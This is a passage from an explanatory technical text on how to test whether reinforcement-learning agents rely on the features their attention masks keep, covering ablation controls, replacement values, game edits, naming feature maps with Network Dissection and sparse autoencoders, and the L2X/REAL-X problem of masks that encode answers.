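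Lu and colleagues could check the masks against a known answer only in a toy game on a four-by-four grid. The input is a list of six coordinates, two each for the agent, a monster and a treasure. The mask for the treasure's reward should keep the agent's and the treasure's coordinates, and the mask for the monster's penalty should keep the agent's and the monster's. They measured the distance from these ideal masks and counted anything below 1 as good. Q-Mask scored 0.51 and R-Mask scored 1.91. R-Mask's treasure mask still let the monster's coordinates through, yet in the example they give, its reward predictor estimated 1.998 for a move onto the treasure, close to the true reward of 2.

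## How can one test whether an agent relies on the features its mask keeps?

In the most direct test, an experimenter freezes the trained agent's weights and runs the agent with only the kept features, then with only those features removed. The experimenter compares both results with the results for randomly chosen features. Other tests replace the features' values or change the game itself.

### Keeping, removing and picking at random

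| Run | Features left on | Expected result if the agent relies on the kept features |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | All | The baseline |
| Keep | Only the kept ones | Same behaviour as the intact agent |
| Remove | All except the kept ones | Much worse than the intact agent |
| Random keep | As many as the mask keeps, picked at random | Worse than the keep run |
| Random remove | All except that many, picked at random | Better than the remove run |

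The keep run tests sufficiency and the remove run tests necessity. The random runs show how much of each result comes from the number of features alone, since removing any 400 of 512 maps would probably cripple an agent.

Comparing the learned mask with a single random mask is not enough, because the random one may be unusually good or bad. If an experimenter draws 99 random masks and the learned mask beats them all, a mask picked at random would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The maps that the random masks keep should also be about as active as those the learned mask keeps. Selective Particle Attention tends to keep active maps, and removing those takes away more of the next layer's input than removing less active ones. The comparison has little statistical power when the learned mask keeps nearly every map. Two random masks that each keep 487 of 512 maps share about 463 of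 them, so their scores will probably be similar.

Inverting a binary mask removes the features it keeps, but this doesn't work for an attention vector. The vector (3/7, 1/7, 3/7, 0), for example, inverts to (4/7, 6/7, 4/7, 1), which passes the two most heavily weighted maps more strongly than the original did. An experimenter therefore has to choose a cut-off and turn the vector into a binary mask before inverting it. Even then, a collapse in performance like the one Itaya and colleagues saw with inverted masks could happen because the input is unfamiliar to the agent, not because the agent relies on the removed features.

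Removing all the kept features together can't show that each one matters. The catching agent with the fallback fails when redness, paddle position and background are all removed, but performs as well as before when only redness is removed. A test should also remove features one at a time, and in pairs where two of them may duplicate each other.

The experimenter can measure the effect by replaying recorded frames and counting how often the agent's action changes, or by letting the agent play and recording its score. In play, one wrong move can lead to screens the agent has never seen, so a few changed actions can have a large effect on the score. The score can also stay the same even when many actions change.

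Repeating the mask search on one trained agent tests only whether the search gives consistent results. Repeating it on new agents trained from different random seeds shows whether the result holds for the training method or only for one agent.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

A network needs a number in every input position, so removing a feature means replacing it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and they differ in what they substitute. The choice of replacement can reverse the result, as it does in the catching game when redness is removed. The table assumes that circles are equally likely to fall in any of the ten columns and that a replacement stays in place while a circle falls.

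| Replacement for the redness map | Agent that follows red | Agent with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Runs to the left wall | No change |
| Average over training frames | Hovers around columns 5 and 6 | Misses circles in columns 1 to 3 |
| Map from a random frame | Misses about 70 percent of circles | Misses about 36 percent of circles |
| Map from a frame with the circle in the same column | No change | No change |

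A redness map of zeros matches a screen with no red on it, which never occurs in this game while a circle is falling. The average map is a faint band across ten columns, which no single frame produces either. The table assumes that the agent reads the middle of the band. A map from another frame is realistic by itself, but it can put the red object in column 3 while the roundness map puts the circle in column 8. The fallback agent has never seen the two maps give different columns, and it follows whichever column is further right. Redness therefore appears unnecessary for this agent when the test uses zeros, and important when it uses a map from a random frame.

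The last row comes closest to what Covert and colleagues recommend. They argue that a removed feature should take values that are likely given the remaining features, because only this choice is consistent with the rules of probability. This choice also avoids impossible combinations of features. However, it measures the information that a feature adds to the others, and redness adds none when roundness is present. Redness would therefore appear unnecessary in this test, even for the agent that locates the circle by redness alone.

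A value of zero can also carry information. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that collects keys and a gem in a maze. Strongly negative values in its feature maps mark places it still has to visit, and they rise towards zero after it collects the object there. Setting part of a map to zero therefore signals to the later layers that nothing remains to collect in that region. In a maze with four arms, zeroing the maps in three of them sent the agent into the fourth every time, although every path stayed open.

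That experiment also reduced the set of zeroed channels step by step. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region every time, whichever object lay there. Zeroing only 12 of these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent.

Sometimes the choice of replacement value hardly affects the result. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) tested a network that simulates Atari games by replacing one piece of its encoded image at a time. Ranking the pieces by their effect gave nearly the same order with zeros as with averages (a rank correlation of 0.93) or random values (above 0.99). This result is for a simulator, not a policy, but the same check takes little compute and works for any agent. If two replacements give different results, the experimenter should report both.

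Retraining the agent after removing a feature avoids unfamiliar input, but it tests whether an agent can learn the task without that feature, not whether the original agent used it. A new catching agent could score perfectly without redness even if the old one relied on it. If a new agent trained without paddle position failed, the other maps probably could not supply that information. Krauss and Yairi's agents trained with inverted masks provide this kind of evidence about the task.

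### Removing units from Pong and Freeway agents

Norton ran keep and remove tests on agents with frozen random encoders. The encoder feeds a trained layer of 64 units, and Norton removed units from this layer by setting them to zero. Like the units that Chang and colleagues gated, these are not individual feature maps. Norton used all units with an average output above 0.01 as the mask, rather than searching for one.

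In agents with frozen encoders, most of the 64 units became inactive during training, although training did not penalise active units. The table compares three of these agents with three whose encoders were also trained. Scores are averages over 100 games of Pong, where −21 means losing every point.

| Encoder | Active units | Intact score | Score without the active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21.0 |
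| Frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +14.4 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.5 | −21.0 |

All six agents scored almost the same with only their active units as they did intact. In further runs, an agent with three active units scored +15.2 intact and +14.8 with those three alone. Another, with one active unit, scored −0.9 intact and −2.0 with that unit alone.

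The trained encoders' results can't show which units matter, because all 64 units were active. The remove run therefore switched off the whole layer, and the keep run switched off nothing. The frozen encoders have a milder form of the same problem. Their other units were almost inactive, so removing the active ones left the next layer with little besides its biases, which are fixed numbers that it adds to its input. Such an agent does nearly the same thing whatever is on the screen, and in Pong that loses every point. The fall to −21 therefore shows little more than that the agent needs to see the game.

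The keep runs for the frozen encoders are more informative, because a unit with a low average could still respond strongly to a few important frames. In these runs, any such responses made little difference to the score.

Norton reports no results for random masks. Removing five random units would be a weak control anyway, since about two-thirds of such sets would contain none of the five active units. Removing only some of the active units would be a more informative test.

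Norton tested this with one agent that had three active units. Removing unit 54 cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4, even though the unit's output revealed almost nothing about which action the agent would choose. The output did correlate with the agent's value prediction, and Norton concludes that the unit mainly serves that prediction. That role can't explain the lower score, because only the policy output chooses actions during a test game. Unit 54 must also affect the policy. It may be informative only in combination with the other two units, like one input of the XOR example, or the policy may need it as a roughly constant input.

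A remove run also needs an agent that scores above the minimum with all its units on. After 5 million training steps, two of Norton's three agents already scored −21.0 with all their units on, so removing units could not lower their scores. Norton reports that removing the active units at that point gave −21, and takes this as a sign that the agents depended on those units before they learned to play.

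In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. An agent that always presses "up" earns about 65 percent of the best score without using any visual input. The table shows three agents with frozen encoders, each from a different seed or training setup.

| Active units | Intact score | Score without the active units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

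The agent with four active units appears to have selected a small set of features, but removing them had no effect on its score. Norton calls such units vestigial and concludes that one cannot tell from the number of active units whether an agent uses them. The first two agents had the same training setup but different seeds, which is a good reason to test agents from more than one seed.

Norton classifies the five units of the second agent as functional because the score fell to zero without them. But with all its units intact, the agent scored 20.8, no better than agents that always press "up", which scored about 22. When Norton removed the active units of the following layer instead, the score rose to 22.4. The five units may therefore have supplied a constant that kept the agent pressing "up", much as the background map supplies a constant in the catching game. Replacing their outputs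 with outputs from other frames would test this. If the score stayed at 20.8, the agent would need the units to be on but would not be using them to see the traffic.

### Swapping and editing channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used that kind of replacement as its main test. The agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese.

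They then replaced those 11 channels with values from a different maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The action changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

Both swaps bring in values from another maze, so any disruption from swapping should affect both figures. The gap of 29 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the agent uses these channels for the position of the cheese. The 11 percent suggests the channels also carry other information. Even an agent that relied on them completely would not change its action every time, because the old and new positions can require the same move, and in some mazes the agent heads for the corner anyway.

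A second experiment on 30 mazes compared these channels with 11 others picked at random. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the chosen channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position could differ. But the effect was small, and Mini and colleagues describe it as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The average includes many squares where the cheese doesn't affect the best move, so it may hide larger changes at a few important squares.

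The researchers could also steer the agent by editing a single channel. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. They measured success as the average probability, per step, of following the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways to locate it. If so, the 11 channels are not sufficient, and a mask that kept only them would describe only part of the mechanism.

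Steering is weaker evidence of reliance than swapping, because it may insert a value that the network never produces. In the maze with keys and a gem, most of the edits that redirected the agent by changing one channel at one location needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. These edits show what the later layers can respond to, which may differ from what they respond to in ordinary play.

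*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a game of running and jumping past hazards to reach a coin. The researchers identified features that seemed to detect buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one or the other. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
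|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

In this test, counting failures by cause gives much stronger evidence than a total score would. If the first edit had damaged the network in general, all kinds of failure should have become more common, but only collisions with buzzsaws did. The second edit also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

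The last row shows how often the agent fails when it can't see buzzsaws at all. The first edit increased failures by only about 39 percent as much, so the agent must have had another way to detect buzzsaws. A remove run on a mask could use the same benchmark. If hiding an object in the game harms the agent's performance far more than removing the features that supposedly detect it, the mask probably leaves out some of the features the agent uses.

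### Changing the game instead of the network

Changing the game avoids the problem of replacement values because the game itself draws the image the network receives. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this approach to test claims based on saliency maps. They first collected 46 such claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

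Their own experiments used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and the displayed score. Blurring or blanking out pixels, by contrast, can produce an image that no state of the game would generate. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, wrote down three claims that the saliency maps suggested, and worked out what should happen under each claim if the game changed.

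The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The evidence was that the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the map should highlight a tunnel wherever it was. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so it did not support a general claim about tunnels. But the experiment measured saliency, not the agent's aim, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels.

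In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, setting it to random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, and it did worst when the score was reset or random.

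The agent therefore responded to the displayed score. However, saliency did not show how much the display mattered, because the display stayed about as salient under all four changes. With one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Random scores are also unfamiliar input, so the experiment does not show how much the agent uses the display in a normal game.

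The third claim was that enemies became more salient as they approached because the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. In ordinary play, saliency maps made by blurring parts of the image showed a weak relationship between distance and saliency for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13. Something else that varies during play probably produced the original pattern.

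A later experiment gave a more favourable result. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first had one ball, the second added a ball worth no points, and the third had two balls that were both worth points. They measured how strongly each ball contributed to the units the agent uses to choose its action. They then sent both balls towards the agent's side on 100 different trajectories, timed so that the agent could hit only one.

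The agents tended to prefer the ball that the measure ranked higher. Those trained with the worthless ball still gave it some weight and sometimes hit it. The forced choice makes this a fair test, because the measure could easily have ranked the wrong ball higher.

Tests that change the game also need a control change of equal size. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recoloured the bricks in Breakout in one test, and the score display and the wall above in another, so that both tests altered a similar number of pixels. The same method could test a mask for the catching agent. If the mask keeps redness and drops roundness, the experimenter can turn both falling objects green in one test and turn both into triangles in another. An agent that follows red should lose track of the circle in the first test and still catch the red object in the second.

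## How does one find out what a selected feature map represents?

A learned mask gives only the index numbers of the feature maps it selects. It may keep maps 17 and 203 out of 512 without showing whether map 17 responds to round shapes, red ones or something with no everyday name. Researchers work out what a map represents by comparing its activity with images, labelled objects or the state of the game. They have also designed agents whose selected parts are easier to recognise than ordinary feature maps.

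### Why maps and concepts don't match one to one

A network often represents more quantities than a layer has units. The layer then stores overlapping mixtures of them, an arrangement known as superposition (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*). Each unit contains parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several units.

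Several maps can also represent one object because the object has several parts. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), the important units for recognising a Lakeland terrier included detectors for dogs' faces and body fur. An agent might still recognise the dog if a mask dropped the fur map.

A disentangled representation would avoid both problems. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes three ways to measure disentanglement: how many factors each dimension captures, how many dimensions describe each factor, and how much information single dimensions hold about a factor. A map that responds to both redness and roundness scores poorly on the first measure, while a representation that spreads colour over ten maps scores poorly on the second.

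Blakeman and Mareschal expected disentangled features to make masks easier to find as well as easier to interpret, because a mask would need only a few separate features instead of a particular combination. They compared this to the late stage of human vision, which represents faces in a way that lets a person find one by attending to a single feature. They also proposed applying the filter to earlier layers of VGG-16 to see whether it does worse with less abstract features.

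*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) introduced a method that learns separate variables for the things an agent can control independently. In the catching game, this should isolate the paddle's position. But the agent controls neither the colour nor the shape of the falling objects, so the method might not separate redness from roundness.

### Three ways to name a map

The simplest way is to look at the images that activate a map most strongly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), online workers labelled units from such images, and around 60 percent of the units in each layer passed the threshold for a consistent label. However, the strongest responses may be unrepresentative, and a mask that keeps a map passes on its weak activations as well as its strong ones. Ahmed and colleagues note that a unit's strong activations tend to occur on a few similar frames, while its weak ones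 are spread over many kinds of frame.

A second way is to measure how well a map's activity overlaps with labelled objects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each map, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. They stretched the map to the size of the photograph and marked the area M above that value. They then compared M with the labelled area L for each concept, adding up the areas over the data set:

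IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

The researchers counted a map as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score for that concept exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept only the one with the highest score, so a map named after one concept may detect others too.

If M and L are equally large, they need to share only about 8 percent of their area to score 0.04. That is well above chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5 percent of the images would score about 0.0025. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples shown score no more than 0.30. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the method to compare networks,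 but interpreting a mask requires the name of each individual map to be right.

In a more direct check, human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names for interpretable units in the highest convolutional layer of the AlexNet network, compared with 91 percent of names written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic names and 82 percent of those written by people.

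To test whether it makes sense to name individual maps, Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 maps of AlexNet's highest convolutional layer. The rotation preserves all the information but makes each new unit a mixture of the original maps. The number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80 percent. Individual maps are therefore much easier to name than arbitrary mixtures, although some mixtures also matched a concept.

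*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. The 512 maps of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Blakeman and Mareschal's masks select among 512 maps at the same stage of a VGG-16, but theirs was trained on a different set of photographs. Maps with the same number in the two networks are unrelated, so the comparison would have to be run again on Blakeman and Mareschal's network.

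Labels based on photographs may also mislead when applied to a game. Bau and colleagues' method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". The person's label would be much more useful in a game without crosswalks.

The third way avoids this problem by comparing a map with variables from the game, such as the position of each object. This requires the variables to vary separately. In the catching game, the redness map follows the red object and the round object equally well because they are the same object. If an experimenter swaps the colours in half the frames, the map will follow the red object in all of them but the round one in only half. The paddle map would also correlate with the circle's position during skilled play, because the agent keeps its paddle under the circle, so some frames should have the paddle placed at random.

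All three methods establish what a map's activity accompanies, and a separate test has to establish whether the agent relies on the map.

### Separating content from place

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, designed an Atari agent that searches each frame with four queries. Its encoder turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. For the search, each cell has eight numbers that describe its content and 64 fixed numbers that encode its position. A query has 72 numbers to match. Multiplying the query and the cell's numbers entry by entry and adding the results gives a score in two parts:

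score = what + where

The attention weight of a cell is proportional to exp(what) × exp(where), and the weights over all cells sum to one. If "what" exceeds "where" by more than 2.3, the content part contributes over ten times as much to the weight as the location part. The researchers coloured such cells red, and cells with the opposite imbalance blue.

In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon using both content and place, then tracked approaching cars using mostly content. Another used mostly place to stay on the area just ahead of the player's car, and seemed to detect anything that entered it. A mask over feature maps could not show this difference because it treats every position alike.

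In Seaquest, the researchers also pasted an enemy fish into the picture in an unexpected place, and the agent attended to it, approached and fired. Because the fish existed only in the pixels, it could not be destroyed, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent was not just following a memorised pattern of enemy positions.

Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407 percent of human performance, compared with 285 percent for a network without attention or memory. It did much worse than that network in some games, such as Battle Zone, where it scored 2 percent and the other network scored 152 percent.

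The design can show that the agent is searching by content, but not which content it is searching for. The eight content numbers have no labels, and neither do the other 120 numbers the agent receives from the cells it attends to. If a content query directs attention to the circle in the catching game, it could be matching the circle's red colour or its round shape. A cell can also hold information from earlier frames, because the encoder has its own memory.

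### Keeping ten patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced AttentionAgent, which selects parts of the image instead of features. It divides a 96-by-96-pixel frame into 529 overlapping patches, each seven pixels wide. For each patch, the agent divides one unit of weight among all the patches. It keeps the ten patches with the most total weight and passes only the positions of their centres to a small network that chooses the action.

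That network therefore receives 20 numbers per frame, whereas a single map kept from VGG-16 passes on 49. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, few enough to train with an evolutionary method. This method also works without a gradient, which matters because a top-ten selection has no useful one.

AttentionAgent averaged 914 on a car-racing task that counts as solved above 900 points. Without further training, it scored 866 when the colours changed, 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen, and 898 with a red blob beside the track. An ordinary agent trained with the PPO algorithm fell from 865 to 505, 615 and 855 respectively under the same changes.

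Anyone can see what the ten patches contain, but their content does not always explain how the agent uses them. In a game about dodging fireballs, for example, the agent selected the fireballs and a portrait at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect it used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances.

Tang and Ha (2020) describe a more extreme case in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a new racing agent with random noise in place of the grass. The agent selected only patches of noise and still got around the track, though not well. Tang and Ha think it worked out where the lane was from the number of selected patches on each side. Someone who saw only the selected patches might conclude that the agent ignored the road.

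Unlike a mask over feature maps, this design discards information about colour and shape after the vote. It would suit the catching game only if the vote itself could pick out the right object. As with Krauss and Yairi's masks, the discarded parts can still influence the selection, here through their votes.

### Lining up the mask with the pixels

A spatial mask on a feature grid has to be stretched before anyone can lay it over the image, and the highlight may then miss the object. The cause is the overlap between the windows that a convolutional layer reads. Pham gives a formula for the horizontal shift. Let W be the width of the image, L the width of the window and S the number of pixels between one window and the next. For a pixel at offset l inside window m, counting from zero, the shift is

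D = mS(1 − r) + l(1 − rS/L), with r = 1/(1 + (S − L)/W)

A pixel's offset is its true position minus its position in the stretched mask. Suppose an 84-pixel-wide image goes through a layer with eight-pixel windows spaced four pixels apart. The layer's output grid has 20 columns, and stretching it to the width of the image makes each column 4.2 pixels wide.

| Window | Pixels that it reads | Pixels that the mask highlights |
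|---|---|---|
| First (m = 0) | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4.2 |
| Eleventh (m = 10) | 40 to 48 | 42 to 46.2 |
| Last (m = 19) | 76 to 84 | 79.8 to 84 |

Here r = 1.05. For an object at the left edge of the last window, m = 19 and l = 0, so D = 76 × (1 − 1.05) = −3.8. The highlight is 3.8 pixels too far right.

The error grows when layers are stacked. A common Atari encoder has three layers that together act like one 36-pixel window moving eight pixels at a time. An object in the centre of the first window is at pixel 18, but its highlight is centred at pixel 6. If S equals L, the windows do not overlap, r is 1, and the shift is zero everywhere.

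Pham's Interpretable Feature Extractor therefore begins with non-overlapping windows. Two small layers compute an attention value for each location, and the extractor multiplies the features by these values. Ordinary overlapping layers come afterwards, so they can help the agent learn without shifting the attention mask.

The table gives scores on 57 Atari games as percentages of human performance. The original table labels the larger figures as medians, but its headings are probably reversed, because a few very high scores usually make the mean larger than the median in Atari results.

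| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 922 | 140 |
| Ordinary encoder with attention | 955 | 146 |
| Non-overlapping layers only | 896 | 134 |
| Interpretable Feature Extractor | 944 | 157 |

The better alignment therefore lowered the score little or not at all. On six games, the agent also scored slightly higher than Mott and colleagues' agent, with a median of 1,550 percent against 1,513 percent, after training on a quarter as many frames.

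Pham offers example images and the formula as evidence of better alignment, not measurements of the masks. The examples also show trails behind moving objects because the input combines four frames. Even an accurate mask shows which object the agent attends to but not which property of the object matters. For example, a highlight exactly on the red circle doesn't show whether the agent is following its color or its shape.

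### Splitting activations into more units

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations x of one layer in a trained network and rebuilds them from a large collection of directions uᵢ, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, and αᵢ is the strength of unit i, which is zero or positive. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

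The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many units. If each unit follows one quantity, only the units for quantities present in the scene have to be on.

The result depends on which features occur together. Suppose the redness and roundness maps in the catching game both read 1 whenever a circle is visible. Two units, one for each map, would reconstruct these values with strengths that add up to 2. A single unit whose direction lies halfway between them would need a strength of only √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty on total strength favours the single "red circle" unit. This unit is less useful than the original maps for deciding whether the agent uses colour or shape.

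#### Robot policies

Ahmed and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three robot policies that follow written instructions using camera images. For one of them, OpenVLA, the autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 units, about 40 to 50 of which were active at a time.

Before looking at any units, the researchers fixed a list of possible names, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". For the simulated robots, they used the simulator to determine when each name was true. A unit could receive a name only if the name was true in at least 90 percent of the cases when the unit was on (precision) and the unit was on in at least 5 percent of the cases when the name was true (recall). The name then had to pass the same test on episodes that had not been used to choose it.

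The names given to OpenVLA's units still applied on new episodes, while the naming rule gave no names to the model's ordinary neurons or to the units from an untrained copy. For another policy, π0.5, the units covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the layer's original values and 8 to 11 for random directions. These comparisons show that the rule does not assign names to everything.

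Because the recall requirement is low, an inactive unit is hard to interpret. A unit named "bowl grasped" could be inactive in 95 percent of the frames where the robot is holding the bowl. Several units can share a name, which reduces the problem, but inactive units are still weak evidence that the policy has failed to represent the grasp.

The team also forced named units to 1.5 times their highest recorded strength while OpenVLA controlled the robot. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

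In π0.5, forcing the unit for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while forcing random units gave 0.48. The researchers argue that the name is still correct, because directions fitted to the labels also pointed against the policy's response. The unit predicts the movement accurately, but its name wrongly suggests that forcing it pushes the arm in that direction.

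The named units detected failures of π0.5 about as well as the full activations did, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.988. AUROC is the chance that a failed episode gets a higher warning score than a successful one. The units were much less useful for explaining failures. Notes written from their activity were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

The autoencoder also left 22 percent of the variation in OpenVLA's activations unexplained on new starting positions in one group of tasks. If the policy uses anything in that remainder, no autoencoder unit represents it. A mask over ordinary feature maps leaves no such remainder, because every number it passes on belongs to a known map, even if nobody can say what that map represents.

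#### A game with hidden rules

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that puts objects of four shapes into four buckets. One of two rules determines the correct bucket for each shape. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but it can find out by trying a move and seeing whether the game accepts it. The agent receives the board as a list of symbols rather than pixels.

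For each shape and bucket, the researchers grouped the units with a precision of at least 80 percent. They measured how often at least one unit in the group was on when the agent chose that shape or bucket, and how often the agent chose it when at least one unit was on. They averaged the results over 10,000 samples that the autoencoder had not trained on.

| Concepts | Matching decisions that the group covers | Precision of the whole group |
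|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

A group can be much less precise than its members. If four units are each on for the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also on for 20 wrong ones that the others are not, each has a precision of 80 percent. Together they cover 80 correct and 80 wrong decisions, so the group's precision is only 50 percent. The perfect coverage of the buckets is therefore weak evidence by itself.

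The autoencoder was trained to predict the agent's scores for possible actions as well as to rebuild the activations. This encouraged its units to carry information about the agent's choices, which helps to find units related to behaviour but makes it less surprising that some of them match the chosen bucket.

Some individual units had more specific meanings. One was on at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that is correct under only one rule and succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing that rule. Another was on when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which was consistently correct. Tan and colleagues did not switch these units off or force them on, so it is unknown whether the agent's strategy depends on them.

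## Why can a mask with good scores still misdescribe the agent?

A good score shows that a network can do well with the features the mask keeps, but not how it does so. The network may get the answer from which features the mask keeps rather than from their values. Another mask may score equally well and suggest a different explanation. The score may also measure how well the features predict reward, when the question is which ones drive the agent's actions.

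### The choice of features can give away the answer

Some methods train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector receives the whole input and produces a mask, and the predictor is trained to give the right answer from the masked input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can learn to compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of features.

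One of these methods, L2X, kept a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0 percent of the digits. The selector had learned to classify the digit and then keep a pixel whose position stood for the answer, and the predictor had learned which digit each position stood for.

This could also happen in the catching game if a selector chose a new mask for every frame. Suppose it keeps only the background map when the circle is to the left of the paddle, only the roundness map when the circle is to the right, and no maps when the two are lined up. The policy could learn to move left when it receives the background map, move right when it receives the roundness map, and stay still when it receives nothing. It would catch every circle. Someone reading the masks would conclude that the agent often uses the background to decide where to move, even though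 the background never changes. Paddle position helps determine every move, but no mask would include it.

A penalty on mask size encourages masks that encode the answer through which features they keep, because this takes few features. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best-scoring solution keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers.

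The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the most useful evidence, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could keep the heart image for some patients and the X-ray for others without keeping troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

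### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X to detect these codes. It is a separate predictor trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the predictor has to learn from the features' values. A predictor retrained on the selector's own masks could learn the code too, so it would not work as a check.

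Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector's own predictor on random masks in the same way. The table gives the results for handwritten digits. INVASE is another method that trains both networks together, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that does the same.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
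| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X shows that separate training made a large difference. The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because REAL-X trains its selector with a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X.

In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods' masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that REAL-X kept what a doctor would need, which may differ from what a network uses.

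### Does REAL-X solve the problem?

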